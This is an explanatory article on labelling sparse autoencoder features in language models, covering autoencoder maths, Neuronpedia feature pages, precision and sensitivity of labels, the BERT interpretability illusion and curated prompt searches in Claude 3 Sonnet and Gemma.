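# Labelling sparse autoencoder features with feature browsers and curated prompts, and testing the labels across languages and formats

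## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what its label claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can describe. Each part is called a *feature*. A feature has an activation on every piece of text the model reads, but it is zero on most of them. Researchers give the feature a short description, such as "diseases and conditions", called a *label*. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied it to a model with a single layer. Within a year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained SAEs on much larger models.

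People who use these features to study, audit or steer a model mostly work from the labels. A label usually comes from reading text that activates the feature. It may fit that text very well but not hold for the same content in Serbian or inside a block of markup, or for what the model goes on to write.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes this as $\mathbf{x}_i = h_i(\mathbf{x}_{i-1})$, meaning that the activation after layer $i$ is a function of the activation after the previous layer. Inside a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step (the MLP) transforms each token's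 vector separately. Each step adds its result to a running vector called the *residual stream*. By the last token of a sentence, the stream can carry information about the whole sentence. Gemma-3-27B, an openly released Google model, has 62 layers, so the stream can be read at 62 places for each token.

The individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, one unit in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, call such activity polysemantic because it has several meanings at once. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own *direction*, a particular mixture of many units. An SAE is a way to search for those directions.

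### The autoencoder

The SAE takes one activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers and rewrites it in two steps. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write them as

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, computes a score for each of $M$ features, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. What remains is the list of feature activations. The decoder, on the right, gives each feature $i$ a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the directions in proportion to the activations:

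$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Suppose only three features have non-zero activations on the token "malaria": diseases at 6.0, tropical places at 2.5 and scientific nouns at 1.1. The reconstruction is the bias plus 6.0 times the disease direction, 2.5 times the tropical-places direction and 1.1 times the scientific-nouns direction. The encoder weights determine when a feature fires, and the decoder weights determine what it contributes. In the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, training adjusts the two sets of weights separately.

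Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0.$$

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The sparsity penalty is the number of active features (the $L_0$ count), and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Neither term involves diseases or any other concept, so the learned features are whichever directions allow good reconstruction with few active at a time. Somebody has to work out afterwards what they correspond to.

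The reconstruction is also imperfect. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. So even a complete set of correct feature labels would leave a fair amount of the model's computation undescribed.

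### When a feature counts as firing

SAEs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$, which decides whether a feature fires at all. The early SAEs used ReLU, which keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero, together with an $L_1$ penalty on the sum of the activations. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with ReLU using a toy example, in which a feature scores 5 on text about disease and 0.5 on some unrelated text. ReLU keeps both scores, so the feature fires weakly on the unrelated text, where it should not fire. Subtracting 1 from every score fixes this but also lowers the true activation to 4, which makes the reconstruction worse. The $L_1$ penalty also tends to lower true activations, because it penalizes their size as well as their number.

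Their alternative, JumpReLU, has a separate threshold $\theta$ for each feature, which training also sets:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\theta = 1$ the two scores become 5 and 0, as one would want.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and zeroes the rest, instead of applying a threshold. Whether the disease feature fires therefore depends on the other features' scores. A score of 5 may be enough on one token but too low on another where $k$ other features score higher. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines the drawbacks of keeping a fixed number of features, partly by counting how often a rare feature that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase. A variant in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets the number of active features vary between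 inputs. Both main designs are in current use. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma and TopK SAEs for Qwen and Llama models.

A feature has an activation on each token, but its label usually describes a whole text, so each study also needs a rule for when a feature fires on a text. The rule can require a non-zero activation on at least one token, or on the last token specifically. The second rule is stricter, so a feature can fire on a sentence under the first rule but not under the second.

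### Why features need labels

There are too many features to inspect by hand. Google DeepMind (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. Its later suite for Gemma 3 has SAEs of roughly 16,000 to one million features, depending on the layer. Even at the smallest width, 16,384, using one SAE on the residual stream after each of Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers gives just over a million features. Few of them are active at once. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the model card for one member of the suite, gives a target of 10 to 20 active features per token in the sparsest setting and 60 to 150 in the densest. A researcher studying one token therefore has a short list of feature numbers and needs a way to find out what each one stands for.

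Language models write most feature labels, using text on which the feature is highly active. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a numerical value, from a concept, which is a quality that a text may or may not have, such as mentioning a disease. A feature is interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A label is a hypothesis that the feature corresponds to a particular concept, and it can be wrong in more than one way.

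### Four claims in one label

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports that the language models Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite both gave the label "diseases and conditions" to feature 8424 at layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B. Someone who reads this label will tend to believe four things about the feature.

The feature fires only on text about diseases. This is *precision*, the share of the texts it fires on that contain the concept. Bricken and colleagues call it specificity.

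The label "diseases" implies that the feature fires whenever a text is about diseases. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of texts containing the concept on which it fires. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity slightly differently, as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to the ones that already activate it. This definition doesn't use a label, so a low score can't be the result of a bad description.

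Karne points out that a label naming content implies that the feature will respond to the same content in another wording, language or script. This property is called *invariance*. The label also implies invariance to presentation, but Mei and Ma (2026) show in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* that the same request can activate different features when the formatting around it changes.

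The final claim, *function*, is that the feature affects the output in a way that fits the label. This does not follow from the other claims, because an SAE learns from activations alone. Bricken and colleagues note that its features could in principle reflect patterns in the text that play no part in what the network does. Researchers test for function by intervening on the feature and observing the output.

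These claims can hold to different degrees for the same feature, as one for Arabic script in the one-layer model shows. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of that model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Precision rises with activation strength, from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Sensitivity is incomplete. In a random sample of text, the feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic-script feature fired on all five. The feature also has the expected function, since setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. "Arabic script" is a good label by most standards, but a monitor that relied on this feature alone would miss some Arabic text.

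Arabic script is an easy case because it occupies known ranges of character codes, so a program can count every instance. A program can't count mentions of diseases this way. For more abstract features, Templeton and colleagues asked a language model to rate about 1,000 activations of each feature against its description, and they set out to establish only precision and influence on behaviour. Every text in that sample had already activated the feature, so the ratings provide no information about sensitivity.

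### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts, 100 mention a disease. A feature labelled "diseases and conditions" fires on 40 of the 1,000 texts, 38 of which mention a disease.

| | Mentions disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Feature silent | 62 | 898 | 960 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is 38/40, or 95%, and sensitivity is 38/100, or 38%. A reader who sees only the texts on which the feature fires, in the top row, will find the label nearly perfect. That reader misses the 62 texts in the row below, which fit the label but don't activate the feature. As Tian and colleagues write, activating examples show "what a feature does but not what it fails to do".

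A sensitivity of 38% does not settle what has gone wrong. The feature may be unreliable, firing on some disease texts and not on others with no pattern anyone can name. Or it may be quite reliable about something narrower. If the 38 texts all concern infections and the other 62 concern diabetes, arthritis and the like, then "infectious diseases" would have been a better label, with the same precision and a sensitivity of 100%. Gao and colleagues cite a real case of this kind: a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every instance of "stop" nevertheless earned a high score. (They describe such an explanation as having good recall and poor precision, because they grade the explanation as a predictor of the feature. Here precision and sensitivity grade the feature as a detector of the concept, so the same error appears as high precision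 and low sensitivity.)

Precision also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose only 10 texts in 1,000 mention a disease, and the feature behaves as before, firing on 38% of disease texts and on 2 in 900 of the others. It will then fire on about 3.8 disease texts and 2.2 others, so precision falls to 63%. Precision measured on a collection rich in medical text may not hold for ordinary conversation.

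### Miss rate and Jaccard overlap

Two further measures are useful for testing invariance. The *miss rate* is the share of cases in which a feature fails to fire on text where its label predicts that it will. In the example above it is 62%, simply the complement of sensitivity. Karne's version is more selective. It begins with pairs of a feature and a sentence in which the feature has already fired on the English original and on a Russian paraphrase, then asks how often the feature is silent on some other rendering of that sentence:

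$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the feature is silent on the new rendering}}{\text{all pairs in the pool}}.$$

If all 38 disease texts in the table qualify for the pool and the feature fires on 30 of them in translation, the miss rate is 8/38, or 21%. This calculation leaves out the 62 disease texts on which the feature never fired in English, so a feature can have a modest miss rate across languages and still have poor sensitivity within one.

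*Jaccard overlap* compares all the features active on two texts rather than following a single feature. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of active features,

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If 12 features are active on an English sentence, 14 on its translation, and 8 on both, then 12 + 14 − 8 = 18 features are active on at least one, and the overlap is 8/18, or about 0.44. The overlap ranges from 0 for sets with no features in common to 1 for identical sets. Because sets of 12 and 14 features differ in size, their overlap can be at most 12/14, or about 0.86.

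An overlap of 0.44 should be compared with a baseline of roughly 0.13, the average Karne found between English sentences and unrelated Russian ones. Two sets drawn at random from 16,384 features would share about 0.01 features on average, so their overlap would be practically zero. Karne's figure is probably higher because some features fire on almost any kind of text. The overlap also doesn't show whether the disease feature is among the eight that both sentences activate or the ten that only one of them activates.

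## Browsing the text that activates a feature most

To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually begin by reading text that activates it. A feature browser gathers that text. Its makers run a large collection of text through the model and the SAE, record each feature's activation on every token, and build a page for each feature from the results. Neuronpedia, a public feature browser, lets users search about 50 million features and similar units.

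### The parts of a feature page

One Neuronpedia page covers feature 418 of an SAE for layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released model from Meta. The SAE belongs to Llama Scope, a set of SAEs from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The feature's label is "instances of the word 'browse' and its variations".

The core of such a page is its top-activating examples, the excerpts on which the feature's activation is highest. An excerpt $d$ contains many tokens, so a browser typically ranks it by its highest single activation:

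$$s_i(d) = \max_{t \in d} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t).$$

An excerpt where the feature fires very strongly on one token ranks above an excerpt where it fires moderately on every word. Colour shows the activation on each token. In Anthropic's 2024 browser, white means no activation and orange means the strongest activation.

Anthropic's browsers also sample excerpts from lower parts of the activation range, which can look quite different from the top examples. Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet "Golden Gate Bridge". Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. The weak activations of a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" include mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. A histogram shows how many tokens fall at each activation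 level, so a reader can judge how much of the feature's activity the top examples represent.

The firing frequency, or *density*, is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. For the "browse" feature it is 0.008%, or eight tokens in every 100,000.

Two further lists show which tokens the feature makes more or less likely to come next. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. To estimate a feature's effect on the scores, a browser multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix $W_U$, which turns the final state of the residual stream into logits:

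$$\mathbf{w}_i = W_U\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

The feature promotes the tokens with the highest values in $\mathbf{w}_i$ and suppresses those with the lowest. Bricken and colleagues used a version of this calculation on their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the logits is close to linear. In a deeper model, the calculation leaves out any effect the feature has through later layers.

The "browse" feature is in an early layer of its model, and its promoted tokens include "lew", "561", "comic" and "majority". None has an obvious connection to browsing, and the highest value is 0.16. On another Neuronpedia page, all ten promoted tokens are forms of "dashboard" or "dash", with values from 1.12 to 2.17. So lists of promoted tokens are informative for some features and close to noise for others.

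The tokens a feature promotes or suppresses can also come from several languages. A feature that Neuronpedia labels "documentation links and related topics" promotes both "concepts" and its Chinese equivalent, and it suppresses "official" along with the French and Chinese words for it. This suggests that the feature's direction has a meaning beyond English on the output side, but it doesn't show that the feature fires on Chinese text about documentation.

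Pages also list similar features. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions,

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away. Neighbours matter for labelling because a large SAE often divides a concept among several features. A single "San Francisco" feature in their SAE with a million features corresponds to two features in the SAE with four million and eleven in the largest. The label "San Francisco" would overstate the range of any one of those eleven.

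Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to these pages, also describes a field where a visitor can type any text and immediately see how strongly the feature fires on it. This lets visitors test the feature on text outside the stored collection, which is the source of the examples, histogram and density.

### From Anthropic's browsers to Neuronpedia

With their 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues published a browser for the features from 90 SAE training runs. For each feature, it showed example texts, output tokens and the effect of removing the feature. The browser underlined a token in blue if setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting that token, and in red if it made the model better. A second view listed every feature active on each token of 25 texts. The 2024 browser for Claude 3 Sonnet added an interactive map of each feature's neighbours.

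Callum McDougall then reproduced Anthropic's design as an open-source library, SAE Vis, so that other researchers could make the same pages for their own SAEs. *SAEDashboard*, a program adapted from his code, produces these pages in large numbers. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, had started Neuronpedia as a site where volunteers explained individual neurons, partly through a game. He later turned it into a host for SAEs, with pages built on SAE Vis. The site still has the original material, and its *Introduction* lists 8.6 million neurons in ten models, with explanations from community researchers.

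As of October 2026, Neuronpedia covers models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 4 31B, and its users can steer a model with a feature as well as read about it. The two main ways to search are by description and by text. A user can enter a description, such as "disease", and get features whose labels have a similar meaning, but a disease feature with a poor label won't appear. The user can also enter a text, which the site runs through the model to find the features that fire most strongly on it. This search doesn't need labels, though the user will probably read them to make sense of the results.

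*New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced a search that breaks the results down by token. On a text about the Magna Carta, the most frequent feature fired on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references. Some features fire on almost everything, so a slider hides those above a chosen density, meaning how often they fire. This can also hide a general feature that the user wants to find. Lin had to raise the limit to find a feature for words beginning with "z", which fires more often than one for "zebra".

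### How a language model writes the label

The usual method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to individual neurons. A program selects excerpts on which the unit is active and pairs each token with the unit's activation on it. A language model reads the pairs and writes a phrase that describes what the high-activation tokens have in common. For the "browse" feature, the excerpt "you can browse the archive" might have an activation of 8 on "browse" and 0 on every other word. A few excerpts like this make the label easy to write. Bills and colleagues also graded each label by how well a model could predict activations from it.

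OpenAI's GPT-4o mini generated the label on the "browse" page using this method. In May 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, the site began offering a version whose prompt also includes the tokens the feature promotes and an instruction to leave out padding such as "phrases related to".

Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* describes a shorter method, modelled on one that Anthropic used. The labelling model receives three things:

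- an excerpt of 24 tokens around the point of highest activation, for each example
- the token with the highest activation
- the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most

Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* is a simpler variant without the output tokens. Both methods give the labelling model only a small window of text around each peak, which excludes the cause if a feature responds to something 200 tokens earlier, such as an instruction at the start of a conversation.

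Including output tokens can help where the excerpts are ambiguous, but it mixes evidence about when a feature fires with evidence about how it affects the output. For example, OpenAI's o3 wrote a label that included "mostly photography terms → photo captions". The photography terms were tokens the feature promotes, so the label partly describes that effect, but a reader may think it describes the text that activates the feature.

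Another entry in a list of recent Neuronpedia labels is a copy of the labelling model's working, including the headings of its input and the start of a plan to "look for commonalities". A fluent label that is too broad is much harder to notice than an obvious failure like this.

Two labelling models can also give the same feature different labels. In the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, one feature fires on the phrase "non-consecutively included" in a sentence about a medical study. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the feature "con", and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano labelled it "science/tech". The first label describes a string of letters and the second a subject, so a short test would distinguish them by checking whether the feature fires on the word "confetti" and on a physics article without those letters.

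The labelling method can affect a label in the same way as the model. Neuronpedia shows two labels for a feature in a later layer of Gemma-2-2B: "references to prompts in user interface design" and "prompt / prompts". Both would look right on familiar English text about software. The longer label implies that the feature will fire on a Serbian sentence about interface prompts, while the shorter one gives little reason to expect that. The predictions are roughly reversed for a sentence about a theatre prompter. Neither label came from text chosen to distinguish the two readings.

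Agreement between models is weaker evidence for a label than it may seem. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku both labelled one feature in Llama-3.1-8B "consciousness", but they used the same method on the same stored activations. Their agreement mainly suggests that "consciousness" is a natural summary of those excerpts. If the excerpts cover only part of what the feature does, both labels will be wrong in the same way.

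### Misses do not appear on the page

A feature page shows only examples on which the feature fired. In the earlier set of 1,000 texts, the feature did not fire on 62 disease texts, so the page could not show them, however many examples it included.

A reader could look for misses in a random sample of the texts that don't activate the feature. Of the 960 such texts, 62 mention a disease, so a sample of 20 would contain one or two misses on average. Misses are harder to find when the concept is rarer. If only 10 texts in 1,000 mention a disease, and the feature behaves as before, about 6 of the 994 texts that don't activate it are misses. The reader would then have to read about 160 texts to find one.

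Density provides a rough check. A feature can't fire on more tokens of a concept than it fires on altogether, so

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{P(\text{fires and concept present})}{P(\text{concept present})} \leq \frac{P(\text{fires})}{P(\text{concept present})}.$$

Suppose Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in a collection and a feature labelled "Arabic script" has a density of 0.05%. The feature can fire on at most 38% of the Arabic tokens, even if it never fires on anything else. This comparison works for scripts and single words because a program can count them. For "diseases and conditions", nobody knows what share of the tokens the label covers, and the feature may fire only on the last token of a disease's name.

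Templeton and colleagues say they found sensitivity harder to measure than precision because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias, and because many features may represent something more specific than their browser shows. The second problem makes the first worse, since a person who writes test sentences from a label that is too broad will produce many that the feature should not fire on.

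For a few concepts, a complete list of cases exists. After finding a feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with "z", Lin ran 427 such words from an English Scrabble list through Neuronpedia's testing service, and the feature fired on all of them. This is much better evidence of sensitivity than any number of top-activating examples, especially as SAEs often fail at this task because a feature for a specific word, such as "zebra", may fire in place of the general one. But Lin tested only words that fit the label, and measuring precision would also have required words that begin with other letters.

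### The text collection behind the page

A browser can only show text from its own collection. Neuronpedia gives the collection's name and size on each page, and both vary considerably. The "browse" page draws on SlimPajama. A Neuronpedia page for the first Gemma Scope suite uses pile-uncopyrighted, a version of the Pile, which is a standard research collection. For Gemma Scope 2, a page for a base model (one not further trained as a chat assistant) uses the same collection, and a page for a chat model uses lmsys and oasst1, two collections of conversations with assistants.

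| Feature page | Text collection | Excerpts × tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B | SlimPajama | 24,576 × 128 | 3.1 million |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma-2-2B | pile-uncopyrighted | 36,864 × 128 | 4.7 million |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma-3-12B | pile-uncopyrighted | 392,802 × 256 | 100.6 million |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma-3-27B-IT | lmsys + oasst1 | 238,145 × 512 | 121.9 million |

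Three million tokens contain few examples of a rare feature. At a density of 0.008%, the "browse" feature would fire on about 250 of them. A feature a hundred times rarer would fire on two or three, and its label would depend on those few examples. The newer collections are more than 25 times as large as the one for Llama Scope, but many of their features are also rarer. The feature on the Gemma-3-27B-IT page has a density that rounds to 0.000%, so it fires on fewer than about 600 of 122 million tokens.

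The page names the collection but gives no breakdown by language or format, so a reader looking at the "browse" feature can't tell how much Serbian or markup the collection contains. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the one-layer model's training data, which gives some idea of its share of the Pile. At that rate, a collection of 3.1 million tokens would contain about 4,100 tokens of Arabic script, or 32 excerpts of 128 tokens. The 100-million-token collection would have about 500 excerpts of 256 tokens. These figures are approximate because models differ in how they split Arabic text into tokens. If one excerpt in a hundred mentions a disease, the larger collection has about five Arabic-script excerpts on diseases and the smaller one probably has none. With so few cases, one would expect a page of English examples whether or not the feature responds to Arabic.

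Ranking excerpts by activation makes the imbalance worse. Suppose a disease feature reaches an activation of 6 on English text and 3 on Serbian. If the collection contains more than twenty English excerpts that reach 6, the top twenty examples will all be English, even though the feature fires on every Serbian text about disease. The lack of Serbian examples is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't fire on Serbian.

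The same problem arises with format. Templeton and colleagues took their text examples from the Pile and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and warn that neither includes the "Human:" and "Assistant:" conversations on which Anthropic trains Claude. The examples for one of their features come from interviews, game dialogue and transcripts with lines marked "Me:" or "Host:". In Claude, this feature fires especially reliably on Human/Assistant prompts, and suppressing it made the model answer questions less like an assistant and more like a person. Someone who had read only the examples might have labelled it "dialogue transcripts" and missed its most common use.

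### One direction with several apparent meanings

A label can change completely depending on which collection of text is browsed. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before SAEs came into wide use. BERT is an early language model from Google that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values.

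For neuron 221, the first dataset was about 164,000 questions from Quora. The sentences that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. The top sentences from novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each list on its own would have supported a confident label, but a different one.

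To see how common this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was top-activating or random. The sets came from four collections totalling 624,712 sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, compared with 4 of the 29 random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

The researchers also tested random directions, which nobody would expect to represent a concept. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets, about the same rate as for neurons. A clear theme in the top examples was therefore not evidence that a direction had a special role in BERT.

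Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region of the space, and nearby sentences tend to be alike, so the sentences furthest in any one direction form a different cluster, with its own theme, in each collection. Outliers also take up a large share of the top places. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top-ten appearances, and one question about a Dr. Dre song appeared in the top ten of 56 neurons. But the effect remained when the researchers removed the outliers. Annotators also contributed to it, since some saw patterns far more readily than others.

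Some directions in BERT did keep their meaning across collections of text. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection and for 1.9% in all four, which is small but well above chance.

SAE features are probably less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons. In a study by Bricken and colleagues, one of the team rated features and neurons from the one-layer model without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole activation range. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. Arbitrary directions also don't look meaningful in every model. Templeton and colleagues built directions in Claude 3 Sonnet by subtracting the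 model's activity on one kind of text from its activity on another, and could not interpret any of them from their top examples.

The text that activates an SAE feature most also depends on the collection being searched. A feature that fires on both song titles and dates will look like a song feature on Quora and a date feature on Wikipedia, however sparse it is.

### Sampling more widely

Sampling text across activation ranges helps with features that have a narrow theme in their top examples and a broader one at lower activations. Bricken and colleagues sampled this way for their ratings because many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one in the top examples. They divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal intervals, sampled from each, and checked whether the examples fitted a single hypothesis. Examples from higher intervals fitted better than those from lower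 ones, so a label written from the top examples alone is likely to make the feature seem more precise than it is.

The work is slow. The rater covered only 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, while Neuronpedia has 50 million entries. Labelling methods such as np_max-act-logits avoid this work by concentrating on peak activations. Even the excerpts from the lowest interval are ones on which the feature fired, and they come from the same collection as the rest.

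Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several collections, which brings in new kinds of text. For neuron 221, a second collection was enough to show that the song label was wrong. Gemma Scope 2 has pages based on documents and pages based on conversations, but for different models, so a reader sees each feature on only one kind of text.

For the disease feature, typing a few Serbian sentences into the test field would be more informative than adding a Serbian collection, provided that each sentence had an English counterpart with the same content. If the collection produced no examples about disease, the feature might not activate on Serbian, or the collection might contain little medical text. If it did produce some, they would not show how many Serbian disease texts the feature had missed.

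## Curated prompt sets for finding and labelling features

In a feature browser, a researcher starts from a feature and looks at the text that activates it. With a curated prompt set, the researcher starts from a concept, writes or chooses a small set of texts about it, and looks for features that activate on them. This avoids the gaps in a browser's text collection, because the researcher can write whatever texts are missing, such as Serbian sentences about disease.

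To find disease features, a researcher might write ten sentences that mention a disease (the positives) and some that don't (the negatives). The researcher runs them all through the model and the SAE, and reduces each feature's activations on each sentence to a single number. A *contrast score* measures how far a feature's numbers on the positives exceed its numbers on the negatives. The researcher ranks the features by this score, reads the browser pages of the highest-ranked ones, and labels them.

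The choice of negatives determines which features a prompt set can rule out. If the positives are hospital reports and the negatives are recipes, features for hospitals, patients and formal prose will score as well as a disease feature. A closer negative for "My uncle caught malaria in Kenya" is "My uncle caught a bus in Kenya", which keeps the person, the verb and the place. But a feature for medicine in general would still score well, so the set also needs a negative that is medical but doesn't mention a disease, such as "My uncle studied anatomy in Kenya".

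### Anthropic's searches in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues used prompts as their main way of finding particular features among millions. In the simplest version, they ran one prompt and looked at the features that fired most strongly on one of its tokens. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top feature was the one they had labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". The next four responded to:

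- the word "bridge" in several languages
- phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu

All five fit the prompt, so the team could not have matched labels to features from the prompt alone. They relied on automatic labels and example texts to do that.

The top features on a prompt often concerned its syntax or punctuation. The team therefore ran several prompts on the same theme, kept the features that were active on all of them, and removed any that were active on negative prompts. They sometimes asked Claude to write the prompts, for example on "AIs pretending to be good". Negative examples were especially useful with images, where some features fired on almost any picture. When the team removed every feature that fired on a photo of Taylor Swift, the top feature for a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge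 was again the bridge feature.

Requiring a feature to fire on every positive prompt is strict. The disease feature in the earlier worked example fires on 38% of disease texts, so it has less than a 1% chance of firing on every prompt in a set of five about disease (0.38⁵ ≈ 0.008). The rule favours features with high sensitivity and features for anything else the prompts share.

The team also used prompts to check whether the SAE had a feature for each member of a family of concepts. They ran a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the final token, and had Claude 3 Sonnet label them. A person then judged whether any label specifically named the concept. Even in the largest SAE, they found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them. A failed search doesn't show that the model lacks a concept, because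 several broader features may represent it together, or its own feature may rank below the top five.

A strong activation also does not show that a feature matters to the output. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, a Los Angeles Lakers feature had one of the five largest effects on the answer but ranked only 70th by activation.

These searches are good at producing hypotheses with little compute. One run of the model gives the activation of every feature in the SAE, so a handful of prompts can narrow millions of features to a list short enough to read. The method also works for concepts that are rare in ordinary text, as long as somebody can write examples.

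### Starting from a list of concepts

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues argue for this kind of focused search instead of displaying every feature at once. They worked with 65,000 features from each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, about 1.7 million in total. A map of that many points is hard to read, and flattening thousands of dimensions into two can separate similar features or place unrelated ones near each other. Many of the features may also be of low quality.

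Their tool instead loads a list of concepts and shows only the features that match them. One list has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and the other has 1,683 academic subjects. The tool makes it easy to see, for instance, that features for food and electronic devices are mixed in early layers and more separate in later ones.

However, the tool looks up each concept word with Neuronpedia's search by description instead of running prompts, so it misses features with poor labels. A search for "fox" consistently returned features for Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. Yan and colleagues name the dependence on automatic labels as a key limitation. The tool is useful for choosing which labels to examine, but the features it retrieves can't count as evidence that their labels are correct, because it used those labels to find them.

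### Which tokens count

Using a set of prompts requires *pooling*, which turns a feature's activations on a prompt's tokens into one value. Suppose a feature's activations on the six tokens of "The malaria patient recovered quickly.", including the full stop, are 0, 6, 2, 0, 0 and 0. The maximum is 6, the sum is 8, the mean is 1.33 and the value on the last token is 0.

The model has processed the whole text only at the last token. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to choose training examples, prefers the last token for this reason and found it slightly better than the mean across tokens. But the last token also reflects what the model is about to write. If every prompt ends with an instruction to classify a sentence, a feature found there may concern the coming answer rather than the sentence.

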